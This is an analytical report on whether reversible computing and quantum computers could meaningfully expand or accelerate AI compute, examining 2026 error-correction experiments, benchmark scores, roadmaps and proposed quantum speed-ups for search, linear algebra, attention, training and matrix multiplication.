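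Slowness is less of a drawback for AI than for most computing, because AI work divides easily among many chips. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that running more reversible chips more slowly saves energy overall, and that cooler chips can sit closer together. But the number of chips needed rises quickly. At half speed, a reversible chip does half as many operations and uses half the energy for each, so it draws a quarter of the power. Four such chips use the original amount of power and do twice the work. Getting ten times the compute from the same power takes a hundred times as many chips. Leakage eventually stops these gains, because a slower chip leaks for longer during each operation.

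Running reversible chips slowly to save energy makes poor economic sense while chips are expensive. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Replacing it with two reversible chips at half speed, if each cost the same as the H100 and were as efficient at full speed, would add $30,000 in chip costs to save $1,500 of electricity. A developer that could not get more power might accept this, but it would need plenty of chips and memory, and memory has been scarcer than chips.

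Vaire Computing, a London startup, has the most advanced test chip described so far. Kahn (2025) reported in May that the company claimed its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives results for the chip, called Ice River, which runs at 500 MHz. Its energy-recovery factor was 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. Any factor above 1 is a net gain, and 1.41 means a saving of 29%, in line with the roughly 30% in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. TechRadar doubts that this will persuade the largest data centre operators to invest.

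An adder is only a small part of a processor. If the same 29% saving applied to all of a processor's logic, and logic used half of the processor's power, the site would save 0.57 × 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 8% of its electricity, counting cooling. Ice River also uses a 22 nm process that is over a decade old, and ordinary chips gain about the same factor of 1.41 in a single year.

Those results may understate what the approach can do, because Vaire's engineers concentrated on the resonator. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that they kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized" and that a second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain and a plan for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. The useful comparison for Vaire's next chip will be its operations per joule as a complete processor,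 at a stated speed and area, against those of a current AI chip. Mechanical computers built from molecules would also save energy by running more slowly.

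## How to read claims about quantum hardware

Better transistors and reversible circuits would cut the energy each operation needs. A quantum computer would instead cut the number of operations, but only for problems with a suitable structure. Today's machines make too many errors to do this for the best-studied useful problems, so most hardware announcements are about how often errors happen or how well a machine deals with them.

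### What a qubit does

A qubit is a physical system with two distinct states, such as two energy levels of an ion, labelled 0 and 1. It can also be in a superposition of both, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size, and destroys the superposition. A quantum gate changes the amplitudes without measuring the qubit. A machine with n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so an exact description of 70 qubits can take about 10^21 numbers.

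A single quantum gate acts on all the amplitudes together, which gave rise to the popular idea that a quantum computer tries all answers at once. But a measurement returns only one string of bits. If the amplitudes are all the same size, that string is random and no better than a guess. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

A single qubit can show this cancellation. The Hadamard gate turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, so measuring at that point is like tossing a coin. A second toss would still be random, but applying the gate again before measuring always gives 0, because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. Researchers know how to arrange this kind of cancellation for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, but not for most.

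### How error correction works

On Helios, Quantinuum's 98-ion machine, a gate between two qubits fails about once in 1,200 uses. Useful calculations need hundreds of millions of gates. Engineers address this by spreading each logical qubit over several physical qubits.

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, so an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. A quantum computer can't do this directly, because reading the qubits would destroy the superposition and no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. It uses a more roundabout method:

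1. Gates entangle a group of physical qubits, linking their states so that the group holds the logical qubit but no single member does.
2. Extra qubits interact with small sets of these data qubits, and the machine measures only the extra ones. The results show whether each set is still consistent, without revealing the stored value.
3. An ordinary computer, the decoder, works out which errors most likely caused the failed checks.
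4. The control software allows for those errors, and the next round begins.

The checks need gates, which add errors of their own. If the physical error rate p is below a threshold, a larger code removes more errors than it adds. The size that matters is the code distance d, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored value without failing any check. For the codes in the experiments below, roughly:

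logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

Raising the code distance by two therefore divides the logical error rate by lambda, which is the threshold divided by p. When p is above the threshold, lambda is less than 1 and a larger code increases the logical error rate.

A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. A code of distance 2 can detect one error but can't locate it, so the operator has to discard the run. Detection needs few extra qubits, but the share of runs that can be kept shrinks exponentially as the computation gets longer.

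Some gates also need many more qubits and operations than others. With many codes, a machine can perform the common "Clifford" gates by acting on each physical qubit separately, which stops a fault from spreading. But ordinary computers can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a universal quantum computer needs at least one other kind, usually the T gate. To perform a T gate, the machine prepares a "magic state" on separate qubits, checks it and uses it up. The next step depends on a measurement, so the decoder has to keep up with the computation. Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, expect that rotating a logical qubit by an arbitrary angle will take dozens of T gates or similar ones, each requiring tens or hundreds of basic hardware operations.

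### Checking the 2026 results

A count of logical qubits means little by itself, because companies use the term for anything from a distance-2 code upwards. Ivezic (2026), in *Scalable Logical Qubits*, checks ten studies against four conditions that Microsoft and the startup Qolab have proposed for a scalable logical qubit. Besides the count, a forecaster needs the error rate per operation, the number of correction rounds, the share of runs discarded and the number of operations per second. The meaning of "operation" also matters, because storing a qubit is easier than computing with it.

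| 2026 result | Logical qubits | Error rate | Correction rounds | Runs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, storage | 1 | 0.0005% per round | 20 | None reported |
| Helios, two-qubit gates | 2 | 0.007% per gate | Up to 29 | None reported |
| IBM and University of Chicago | 64 | About 0.02% per gate | None, detection only | 99.96% |
| Atom Computing, storage | 1 | 0.6% or 3% per round, by error type | Up to 90 | None reported |

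**Helios.** Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored one logical qubit in 73 ions with a distance-7 code. They ran 20 rounds of checks, repeated the experiment 29,000 times and got the wrong value three times:

3 ÷ 29,000 ÷ 20.5 ≈ 5 × 10^-6 per round

The extra half round allows for preparing the qubit. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports the result as a "failure rate of just 0.0005%". With only three failures, the 68% confidence interval runs from 3 to 9 in a million. The trend across code distances is stronger evidence than the record. The distance-3 code failed about 550 times per million rounds and the distance-5 code about 38 times, so lambda was about 12.

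Thailand Business News' *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*, a repost of the company's press release, describes the result as "five errors in a million operations". Those operations were rounds of storage. Gates between two logical qubits failed about 70 times in a million, and the team measured them only up to code distance 5, because two distance-7 qubits would need 146 ions. The experiments included no T gates, and the team did all the decoding afterwards. Ur Rehman (2026) reports in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* that Quantinuum has since run a universal logical computation on Helios with Nvidia chips decoding in real time. The next thing to look for is whether the error rate of such computations also falls twelvefold with each step in code distance.

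If it did, the saving in qubits would be large. Seven more steps would bring the storage error to 5 × 10^-6 ÷ 12^7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-13 per round, at distance 21. Each logical qubit would then need 661 physical qubits. Breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, would take about 1,400 logical qubits, and so about 925,000 physical ones. This fits the estimate of "less than a million physical qubits" by Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, quoted in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026). But the calculation leaves out the qubits that prepare magic states, and it assumes that lambda would stay at 12 in a machine more than 9,000 times the size of Helios.

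**IBM and the University of Chicago.** In July, IBM (2026) announced that a computation on 70 logical qubits had taken about 15 minutes and was beyond the practical reach of classical computers. The task, producing random bit strings with probabilities set by a particular circuit, is useful only as a test.

The claim about that circuit lasted a few weeks. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 H100 chips. Because the qubits formed a line, the simulation could work along it instead of forward in time, which reduced its largest table from 2^70 numbers to 2^35. The calculation took 159 chip-hours, equivalent to less than a second of the capacity of the first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle.

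IBM and Chicago then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which defeats this method, and added the three critics as co-authors. The revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), uses 314 T gates and 64 logical qubits encoded in 76 physical ones. Both teams consider the new circuit out of reach of the classical methods they examined, though a better method could still appear. Rojas was still reporting the original 70-qubit result on 3 December, without mentioning the simulation.

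The experiment only detected errors, although IBM's press release calls the method error correction. The machine kept about 4 runs in 10,000, which gave 1,389 results in 14.5 minutes, or one every 0.6 seconds. If errors are independent, doubling the number of gates squares the share of runs kept, so each result would take about half an hour. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, error detection alone can't scale indefinitely.

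The US company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, according to Ivezic (2026), *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. It used fewer than three atoms per logical qubit, compared with 73 ions on Helios, because its code has distance 2, which is enough to detect an error but not to correct it.

Codes that correct errors can also be dense. Researchers have simulated codes that pack 195 logical qubits into 975 data qubits, or five data qubits each, compared with 37 for the distance-7 code on Helios. The qubits that carry out the checks are extra. The review *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the company QuEra has brought the ratio down to about two to one for storage, but that computing under such protection still requires substantial work. A simulation includes only the errors its programmers put in. Atom Computing's model of its machine, for example,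 predicted fewer errors than the machine made on average.

**Atom Computing.** Neutral-atom machines regularly lose atoms, which limits how long a computation can last. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (Atom Computing and Collaborators, 2026) reports replacing lost atoms from a nearby store, and refilling the store every ten rounds, while the logical qubit survived. Of the two codes tested, the smaller ran for 90 rounds and the larger for 70.

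The error rates are much less impressive. Over four rounds, the smaller code's error rate was only 1.3 times the larger code's, averaged over two types of error. In the long runs, the larger code did no better on one type (0.64% per round against 0.63%) and slightly better on the other (3.0% against 3.4%). Both of its rates are more than a thousand times the rate on Helios. Atom Computing warns against extrapolating from its data, partly because the error rate varied from round to round. The experiment is good evidence that a neutral-atom machine can keep running, but only weak evidence that larger codes will make it accurate.

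### Speed and errors by type of machine

Proctor and colleagues ran the same kind of circuit on several machines to find the largest circuit each could complete with acceptable accuracy. Many of the researchers work for Quantinuum, though Google staff ran the tests on Google's Willow chip.

| Machine | Type of qubit | Largest circuit, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | Superconducting | 216 | 20,000,000 |
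| IBM Boston | Superconducting | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | Ion | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | Ion, distance-3 code | 40 | 4.9 |

Superconducting qubits are tiny circuits on a chip, cooled to near absolute zero. Their gates are fast, but each qubit connects only to its neighbours, so operating on two distant qubits together takes extra gates. Trapped-ion machines are slower because they have to move their ions. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) describes how one such machine, Helios, stores its ions in a ring, sorts them at a junction and carries them to separate zones to be cooled and operated on. This movement lets any two ions interact. Ion gates are also more accurate. Helios's two-qubit gates fail about 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.18% in IBM's experiment.

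Laser beams hold and move neutral atoms, so any two can also be brought together. Neutral atoms are the easiest of the three to collect in large numbers, and physicists have held 6,100 in one array. The benchmark included no neutral-atom machine, but Atom Computing took about 180 hours to collect its main data set, or a few seconds per run of up to eight rounds, including overheads.

The low score with error correction reflects the choice of a simple distance-3 code, whose extra gates added more errors than it could remove, and doesn't mean that error correction has failed. Proctor and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take the equivalent of 250 million of the benchmark's operations, and that calculating an energy level of FeMoco, a molecule at the active site of a nitrogen-fixing enzyme, would take 340 million. Both are about five orders of magnitude beyond the best score.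 In 2026, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorgan also ran small algorithms, including HHL, a method for solving linear equations. A run of around 1,500 operations can check that the steps work together, but only on equations that a laptop solves instantly.

Speed will matter more as the circuits grow. Lavasani and colleagues' neural-network decoders took up to half a millisecond per round of error correction at distance 7 on an H100, about a tenth of the time Helios takes to run the round. At 5 milliseconds per round, performing the 700 million main gates of the RSA-2048 calculation one after another would take at least 40 days. Google's chips complete a round in about a microsecond, but an H100 still performs 100 million times as many operations per second as Willow, so a quantum computer can be faster only on problems where it needs vastly fewer steps.

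### Company roadmaps

Quantinuum is aiming to have a fault-tolerant machine by 2029, meaning one that can keep correcting its errors throughout a long computation. IBM's 2025 roadmap plans Starling for the same year, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates, followed in 2033 by a machine with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. The RSA-2048 and FeMoco calculations each need about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million to a billion of their main gates. On IBM's schedule, the 2029 machine would be too small for either calculation, and the 2033 machine would be roughly the right size.

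Companies have a mixed record of meeting such plans. Rigetti, a US maker of superconducting machines, promised in 2018 to reach 128 qubits within a year, but its newest chip five years later had 84. IBM went from 65 qubits in 2020 to 1,121 in 2023, as planned, but then dropped a plan for more than 4,000 qubits in 2025 and concentrated on smaller, more accurate chips. Quantinuum launched Helios in 2025, as it had said it would the year before. Meeting a target for the number of qubits shows little about computing power, since IBM's best score in the benchmark came from a circuit that used only 6 of a chip's 156 qubits.

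Extrapolating past growth in benchmark scores gives much later dates than the roadmaps do. Proctor and colleagues estimated earlier scores from older test data and found that scores doubled every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM. Going from 1,504 to 250 million takes a little over 17 doublings, or about 24 years at Quantinuum's pace. IBM would need about 42 years. Reaching that level in the early 2030s would require progress about four times as fast.

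This extrapolation could be wrong in either direction, because it covers only machines without error correction. Their scores should level off at around 10,000 unless gates become far more accurate. Error-corrected machines could improve much faster once they pass that level, and Proctor and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 logical qubits encoded in 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones would be enough to pass it. If an error-corrected machine beats every uncorrected one on such a benchmark for the first time, that would be a good reason to move a forecast earlier.

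## How to test whether a quantum computer would speed up AI

Researchers have proposed quantum versions of many of the calculations inside AI. Each would have to save enough operations to make up for the slowness of quantum hardware. Five steps are enough to check whether a proposal does:

1. Name the subroutine that the quantum computer would take over, and estimate its share of AI compute.
2. Compare how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, for the best classical method and for the quantum one.
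3. Divide the quantum computer's lead by the hardware slowdown, which is how many times fewer operations per second it performs than classical chips of equal cost.
4. Add the time needed to load the data and read out the answer.
5. Check that the machine has enough logical qubits and would finish within a useful time.

A claim of an "exponential speed-up" usually rests on the second step alone.

### The slowdown and the crossover size

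Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, estimate a slowdown of about 10^13 for superconducting machines. They compare what a customer can rent for roughly one dollar per second:

- IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit chip, and Rigetti charged $1.30 for a similar one.
- Such a chip runs at about 2 MHz. Error correction would slow it a hundredfold, to around 10^4 logical operations per second.
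- Gates can act on different qubits at the same time, which raises the total to about 10^5.
- An H100 costs $2–4 an hour, so a dollar per second rents over a thousand of them. Together they perform about 10^18 operations per second.
- 10^18 ÷ 10^5 = 10^13.

The classical figure assumes the chips run at their full rated speed, but correcting for that changes the result by less than a factor of ten. The quantum figure is less certain. A 27-qubit chip is too small to hold even one well-protected logical qubit, so a useful machine would probably cost much more to rent. No machine has reached 10^4 logical operations per second in the benchmarks described earlier, and Helios reached only about five with error correction.

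The slowdown determines the crossover size, the problem size above which the quantum computer finishes sooner than classical chips of equal cost. Suppose the classical method takes n steps and the quantum method takes √n. The two finish together when:

10^13 × √n = n, so n = 10^26

At that size the quantum computer takes 10^13 steps. The steps of such algorithms mostly have to run one after another, so the relevant speed is 10^4 steps per second, and the run takes 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Gundlach and colleagues allow a month for a subroutine. A developer could also finish a classical search sooner by renting more chips, because such searches are easy to divide among them. The first sixteen buildings at New Carlisle would perform 10^26 operations in about two days at 40% utilisation.

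The crossover comes much earlier with an exponential speed-up, which reduces n classical steps to log₂ n quantum steps. The table also shows a slowdown of 10^10, which would require quantum computers to improve a thousand times more than AI chips.

| Speed-up | Slowdown | Crossover size | Quantum steps | Time at 10^4 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 10^13 | 10^26 | 10^13 | 32 years |
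| Square root | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 12 days |
| Exponential | 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 | About 50 | 5 milliseconds |
| Exponential | 10^10 | 4 × 10^11 | About 40 | 4 milliseconds |

For a square-root speed-up, the number of quantum steps at the crossover equals the slowdown. To finish within a month at 10^4 steps per second, the slowdown can be at most about 2.6 × 10^10. If quantum computers closed the gap by becoming faster instead of cheaper, the running times would also shrink. A machine with 10^7 logical operations per second would need only 17 minutes for the 10^10 steps in the second row, but AI would still need a search with 10^20 possibilities for the quantum computer to break even.

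These calculations treat each step as a single operation, although real algorithms need many. Gundlach and colleagues varied the work per step for both the quantum and classical algorithms by factors from 10^-3 to 10^4. More work per step delayed square-root speed-ups, but less work barely brought them forward, because the one-month limit still applied. Adding qubits also made little difference, because labelling 10^26 items takes only 87 qubits and a computation would reach the time limit long before it ran out of them.

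### Searching with Grover's algorithm

Grover's algorithm, from 1996, is the standard square-root speed-up. It finds a marked item in an unsorted list of n items with about √n checks, where a classical computer needs about n. All items start with the same amplitude, 1/√n. Each round flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which raises the marked one by about 2/√n. After roughly 0.8√n rounds, a measurement almost certainly returns the marked item.

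AI developers search long lists, for instance when they choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training starts. To use Grover's algorithm for this, a quantum computer would have to train and score a model for every combination of settings in superposition. Each round of the algorithm would include an entire training run. Each combination would also have to get the same score every time, because the algorithm fails if the scoring is noisy. Gundlach and colleagues forecast that a quantum computer would help only when a search needs around 10^24 experiments, while the largest hyperparameter search they know of ran several hundred. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, a quantum computer would help choose the best action only if there were more than 10^20 options.

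Buying more quantum computers wouldn't help much. Splitting the list among a hundred of them would make the search only ten times faster, because the search time is proportional to the square root of the number of items each computer has to search.

A quantum algorithm needs a pattern to exploit to achieve an exponential speed-up. Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, relies on a function that repeats at regular intervals. In November 2026 David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence published a proof, found by a system running an unreleased Anthropic model, that random data offers no such pattern. The result settles the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that it concerns algorithms that answer yes or no. On most random inputs, a classical computer can estimate how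 likely the quantum computer is to answer yes, and the number of times it must read the input is at most a fixed power of the number the quantum computer needs. The theorem counts only these reads, so it doesn't settle how total running times compare. It is still a good reason to ask anyone who claims an exponential speed-up what pattern in the data produces it.

### Solving equations with HHL

Many proposals for quantum machine learning rely on HHL, an algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a known n × n table of numbers, b is a known list of n numbers and x is the list to find. HHL stores b in the amplitudes of a quantum state, splits the state into components that A only stretches, and divides each component by its stretch factor. The number of steps grows with log n, while a good classical method needs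 at least n steps.

In 2015 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed the conditions for keeping that lead, and Gundlach and colleagues add the last one here:

- The computer can prepare the state for b quickly.
- A is sparse, meaning that each row has only a few nonzero entries.
- A's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches anything, grows very slowly with n.
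- The user needs only a summary of x, because reading all n numbers takes at least n steps.
- A has high rank, meaning that its rows are not just mixtures of a few patterns. Classical shortcuts exist for low-rank tables.

Training a large language model breaks at least two of these conditions. The tables of numbers in such models are usually dense, with about 16,000 entries per row in Llama 3.1 405B. A developer also needs every parameter at the end, and DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion of them. Even if reading each one took a single operation, a machine that performs 10^4 operations per second would take over two years to read them all. HHL is much better suited to problems with short answers, such as a regression where the user wants a few coefficients.

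Loading the data can take even longer. In the table above, a quantum computer with an exponential speed-up and a slowdown of 10^13 becomes faster than a classical one at 5 × 10^14 items, when the calculation takes 5 milliseconds. Loading those items one at a time would take about 1,600 years.

### Why quantum memory is hard to build

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is meant to solve the loading problem. Given a superposition of addresses, it would return a superposition of the items stored there. The best-known design, the bucket brigade, is a branching tree of switches. The address qubits enter at the top one after another, and each sets the switch at the next level, which opens a path to the right cell. A memory with a billion cells has about 30 levels, so a query depends on only that many switches along each path, and errors therefore grow slowly with the size of the memory.

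The tree still needs about a billion switches. That number alone isn't a problem, since ordinary memory also has one cell per bit, but a quantum switch must keep its state almost perfectly undisturbed. Error correction would mean constantly operating on all billion switches, which cancels the saving. Without error correction, HHL might still tolerate realistic error rates. But a Grover search of 10^26 items makes about 10^13 queries, so each switch would have to fail less than once in 10^13 uses, compared with about once in a thousand for the best gates today.

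Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *Quantum random access memory*, add an economic argument. If the memory needs active control of every switch, it requires an enormous amount of control electronics, which in many applications could instead run a massively parallel classical algorithm and get the answer just as fast. They prove that most of the theoretical quantum advantage in linear algebra then disappears. The argument would not apply to a passive memory, which needs no energy or control once a query starts, but they found a flaw in every proposal they examined. According to Gundlach and colleagues, their work suggests a practical limit of around 2^40 items, or about 10^12. That is too few for an exponential speed-up to outweigh a 10^13-fold slowdown, but just enough to outweigh a 10^10-fold one.

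Experiments on loading data into quantum computers, with or without quantum random access memory (QRAM), are at an early stage. *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025) reports a test on a superconducting processor, with evidence that the design resists noise. Chik (2026), in *China debuts world’s first superfast quantum memory enabling practical computing*, credits a team led by Zhejiang University with solving the data-reading bottleneck. That is premature, because a bucket brigade needs at least one switch per item, so even a chip with 1,000 qubits could hold no more than about 1,000 items. Other groups load data without QRAM. Udinmwen (2026), in *A new quantum technique tackles one of computing’s biggest obstacles*, reports a claimed record on IBM hardware. The test stored thousands of data points, compared with about 10^13 tokens in a language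 model's training data, and recovered up to 92.3% of protein sequence data.

If someone built a large QRAM, its first use in AI might be clustering. Developers use clustering to group similar documents so that they can remove duplicates and choose better training data. A quantum method called q-means could do this in a time that barely depends on the number of documents, if the documents fall into clearly separate groups. Gundlach and colleagues consider it promising under those conditions. But preparing data probably takes only a small share of AI compute, so even a perfect speed-up would free few chips.

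### Classical replacements for quantum algorithms

Some exponential speed-ups first found with quantum algorithms have turned out to be possible on classical computers. The best-known case is a quantum algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash for recommending products. It treats customers' ratings as a huge table with most entries missing and assumes the table has low rank, because people's tastes fall into a few broad types. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that does nearly as well.

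Tang's method picks rows and columns at random, favouring those with larger entries, and works on the small table that results. Tang explains that a quantum computer can extract an answer from low-rank data only if the signal is strong, and a signal that strong also shows up in a very small sample. The quantum algorithm already assumed that someone had organised the data for fast access, and the natural classical way of organising it allows this kind of sampling. Aaronson recounts in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that Kerenidis and Prakash took part in four hours of talks and questions, after which the group agreed that the proof looked solid.

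Researchers have since found classical replacements for other quantum algorithms in the same way, including HHL for low-rank tables. The running time of these replacements often grows as a high power of the rank and the required accuracy, so they can be slow in practice. The quantum versions therefore keep a lead, but it is smaller and still has to make up for the full hardware slowdown. For this reason, the comparison in the second step should give the classical computer the same access to the data as the quantum one.

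### Attention, training and matrix multiplication

Language models use most of their compute to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), so a quantum computer would have to speed up this multiplication to matter much for AI.

**Attention** is the part of a language model that compares each token with the others in the text. For N tokens, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to N². If only k of the comparisons matter for each token, a quantum method needs about N^1.5 × k^0.5 steps, so it reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most √(N/k). For a text of a million tokens, that factor is at most 1,000, which is far too small to offset a slowdown of 10^13 per step. Breaking even would take a text of at least 10^26 tokens.

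**Training** has attracted more ambitious proposals. Jonathan Allcock and colleagues designed a quantum method in 2019 that pays off when each neuron has many connections. Leaving aside factors that depend on the data:

quantum lead = connections per neuron ÷ √(training examples processed)

Llama 3.1 405B has about 16,000 connections per neuron. At that size, the quantum method takes fewer steps than the classical one only up to about 260 million examples. Splitting 10^13 tokens into examples of 8,000 tokens each gives over a billion examples, so the quantum method would take more steps and be slower even on equally fast hardware.

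Other training methods could be exponentially faster, but only under HHL's conditions. A 2024 proposal by Junyu Liu and colleagues requires networks with very few connections, trained at small learning rates. In 2021 Alexander Zlokapa, Hartmut Neven and Seth Lloyd proposed a method for very wide networks and showed that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, meets its conditions. Their method gives the answers of a trained network but not its parameters, so nobody could copy the trained network onto ordinary chips. Quantum computers might also make it practical to train networks with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Counting the steps needed to read and write data, each iteration takes at least as many steps as the network has parameters, and nobody has shown that the method would work better than the simpler ones developers use now.

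**Matrix multiplication** is where the theory changed most in 2026. Multiplying two n × n matrices row by column takes about n³ operations, and better classical methods had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Most experts expected it to eventually fall to 2, the lowest possible value because the result has n² entries to write down. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives it in explicit form. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper with a proof that no classical method of this kind can do better. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), a computer has checked only part of that proof.

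A quantum method can multiply matrices in about n²/ε steps, where ε is the acceptable error. Ignoring ε, its lead over each classical method is:

| Classical method | Quantum lead | Lead at n = 16,000 | Crossover size at a slowdown of 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row by column, n³ | n | 16,000 | 10^13 |
| Best before October 2026, n^2.37 | n^0.37 | 36 | 10^35 |
| OpenAI's method, n^2.25 | n^0.25 | 11 | 10^52 |

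OpenAI's new method shrinks the quantum lead, but if OpenAI's November proof holds, the classical exponent can't reach 2 and the lead will never vanish entirely. Neither result makes a practical difference for AI. Fast classical methods have such large overheads that few people use anything beyond Strassen's, from 1969, so the table's first row is the fairest comparison with today's chips. Even in that comparison, the matrices would need 10^13 rows, and the quantum computer would take 10^26 steps, or about 300 trillion years at 10^4 steps per second. Allowing for ε, an error of 1% would make the quantum method another 100 times slower.

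### Quantum neural networks

A quantum computer could also run a new kind of model called a quantum neural network. This is a circuit whose gates have adjustable settings, which training changes to reduce the model's error. Small quantum neural networks can run on existing quantum computers without error correction, which is partly why they are popular.

Training a quantum circuit means adjusting its settings to reduce its error, like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the error. This is difficult in many large circuits because the landscape is almost flat everywhere, a problem known as a barren plateau. The slope shrinks exponentially as the circuit gains qubits. If it halves with each qubit, the slope at 30 qubits is about a billionth. Detecting it would take around 10^18 runs, because the precision of a measured average improves only with the square root of the number of runs.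 Circuits with special structure can avoid the problem, but researchers have asked whether the same structure also makes them easy to simulate on a classical computer.

Quantum networks also can't copy their intermediate states, while ordinary training saves intermediate results and reuses them to adjust all the parameters in one backward pass. When Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld compared quantum models with properly tuned classical ones in 2024, they found little or no advantage for the quantum models. This evidence comes from small circuits. Deep learning improved through experiments whose results theory hadn't predicted, and large fault-tolerant machines would allow similar experiments with quantum networks.

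*Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit* (Parker, 2026) reports that Multiverse Computing improved the language model Llama 3.1 8B by adding a quantum circuit and running it on real quantum hardware. The circuit added about 6,000 parameters, less than a millionth of the model's 8 billion. Adding trained classical parameters often improves a model too, so a fair test would compare the circuit with a classical addition of the same size and training.

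### An exponential saving in memory

The strongest result in favour of quantum machine learning concerns memory. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, prove that a small quantum computer can do three tasks for which a classical computer needs exponentially more memory:

- solving linear systems when the user wants one summary number
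- sorting items into two classes, such as positive and negative reviews
- dimension reduction, which compresses each item's many features into a single informative number

In all three, the data arrives as a stream of random samples. The number of qubits the quantum computer needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem size. A classical computer whose memory grows as the problem size to the power 0.99 can't solve the problem with the same data. The proof assumes nothing beyond quantum mechanics and holds even if the classical computer has unlimited time to compute between samples.

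Their method, quantum oracle sketching, builds up access to the data gradually. The simplest case is a table with N entries, each 0 or 1, where a quantum algorithm needs an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude of every entry marked 1. The computer never sees the whole table, only random entries:

1. A register of about log₂ N qubits has one state for each entry.
2. When a sample arrives, a gate rotates the phase of that entry's amplitude by a small angle, πN/M, if the entry is 1. M is the number of samples planned.
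3. The computer discards the sample.
4. After M samples, each entry has come up about M/N times, so the rotations on each entry marked 1 add up to about π, which is a change of sign.

With 1,000 entries and 100,000 samples, each entry appears about 100 times, and each appearance of a 1 adds a rotation of π/100. An entry of 1 that appears 110 times gets a rotation of 1.1π instead of π, so the operation is only approximate. These random errors stay manageable because rotations for different entries act on separate parts of the quantum state, which keeps the error near N/M instead of N²/M.

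The method avoids QRAM because the computer never stores the table, but it needs extra data. An algorithm that uses a table of N entries Q times with a total error of ε needs about NQ²/ε samples, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in general. Ten uses with an error of 1% would take roughly 10,000 samples per entry. To produce its output, the computer makes randomised measurements on repeated runs and compiles them into a small classical model, which can label new items on an ordinary computer.

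The classical limit comes from counting how much information a memory can carry. In the hardest cases, each useful fact is spread over separate blocks of N samples, so the computer must remember part of one block until the next arrives. A memory of S bits can carry at most S bits across each boundary, and M samples contain about M/N boundaries. If the task needs C bits in total, then:

S × M/N ≥ C

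The quantum computer uses about NQ² samples. A classical computer limited to the same number of samples therefore needs at least C/Q² bits of memory. For some problems C is almost as large as N while Q stays constant, so the classical computer needs a memory almost as large as the table.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated the approach on film reviews and on gene activity in single blood cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, it was as accurate as classical streaming methods that used about 10,000 times as much memory, and as methods that stored the whole dataset and used about a million times as much. The team counted each logical qubit as one stored number. The full circuits were too deep to simulate, so the team used its theorems to predict their accuracy.

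These savings are small in absolute terms. A million times 60 is 60 million stored numbers, or about 240 megabytes, which any phone can hold. The quantum method works on any data that meets its conditions, but the classical limit applies to specially constructed hard cases, so a classical shortcut might do well on real reviews. The team left for later work any comparison with methods tailored to each dataset.

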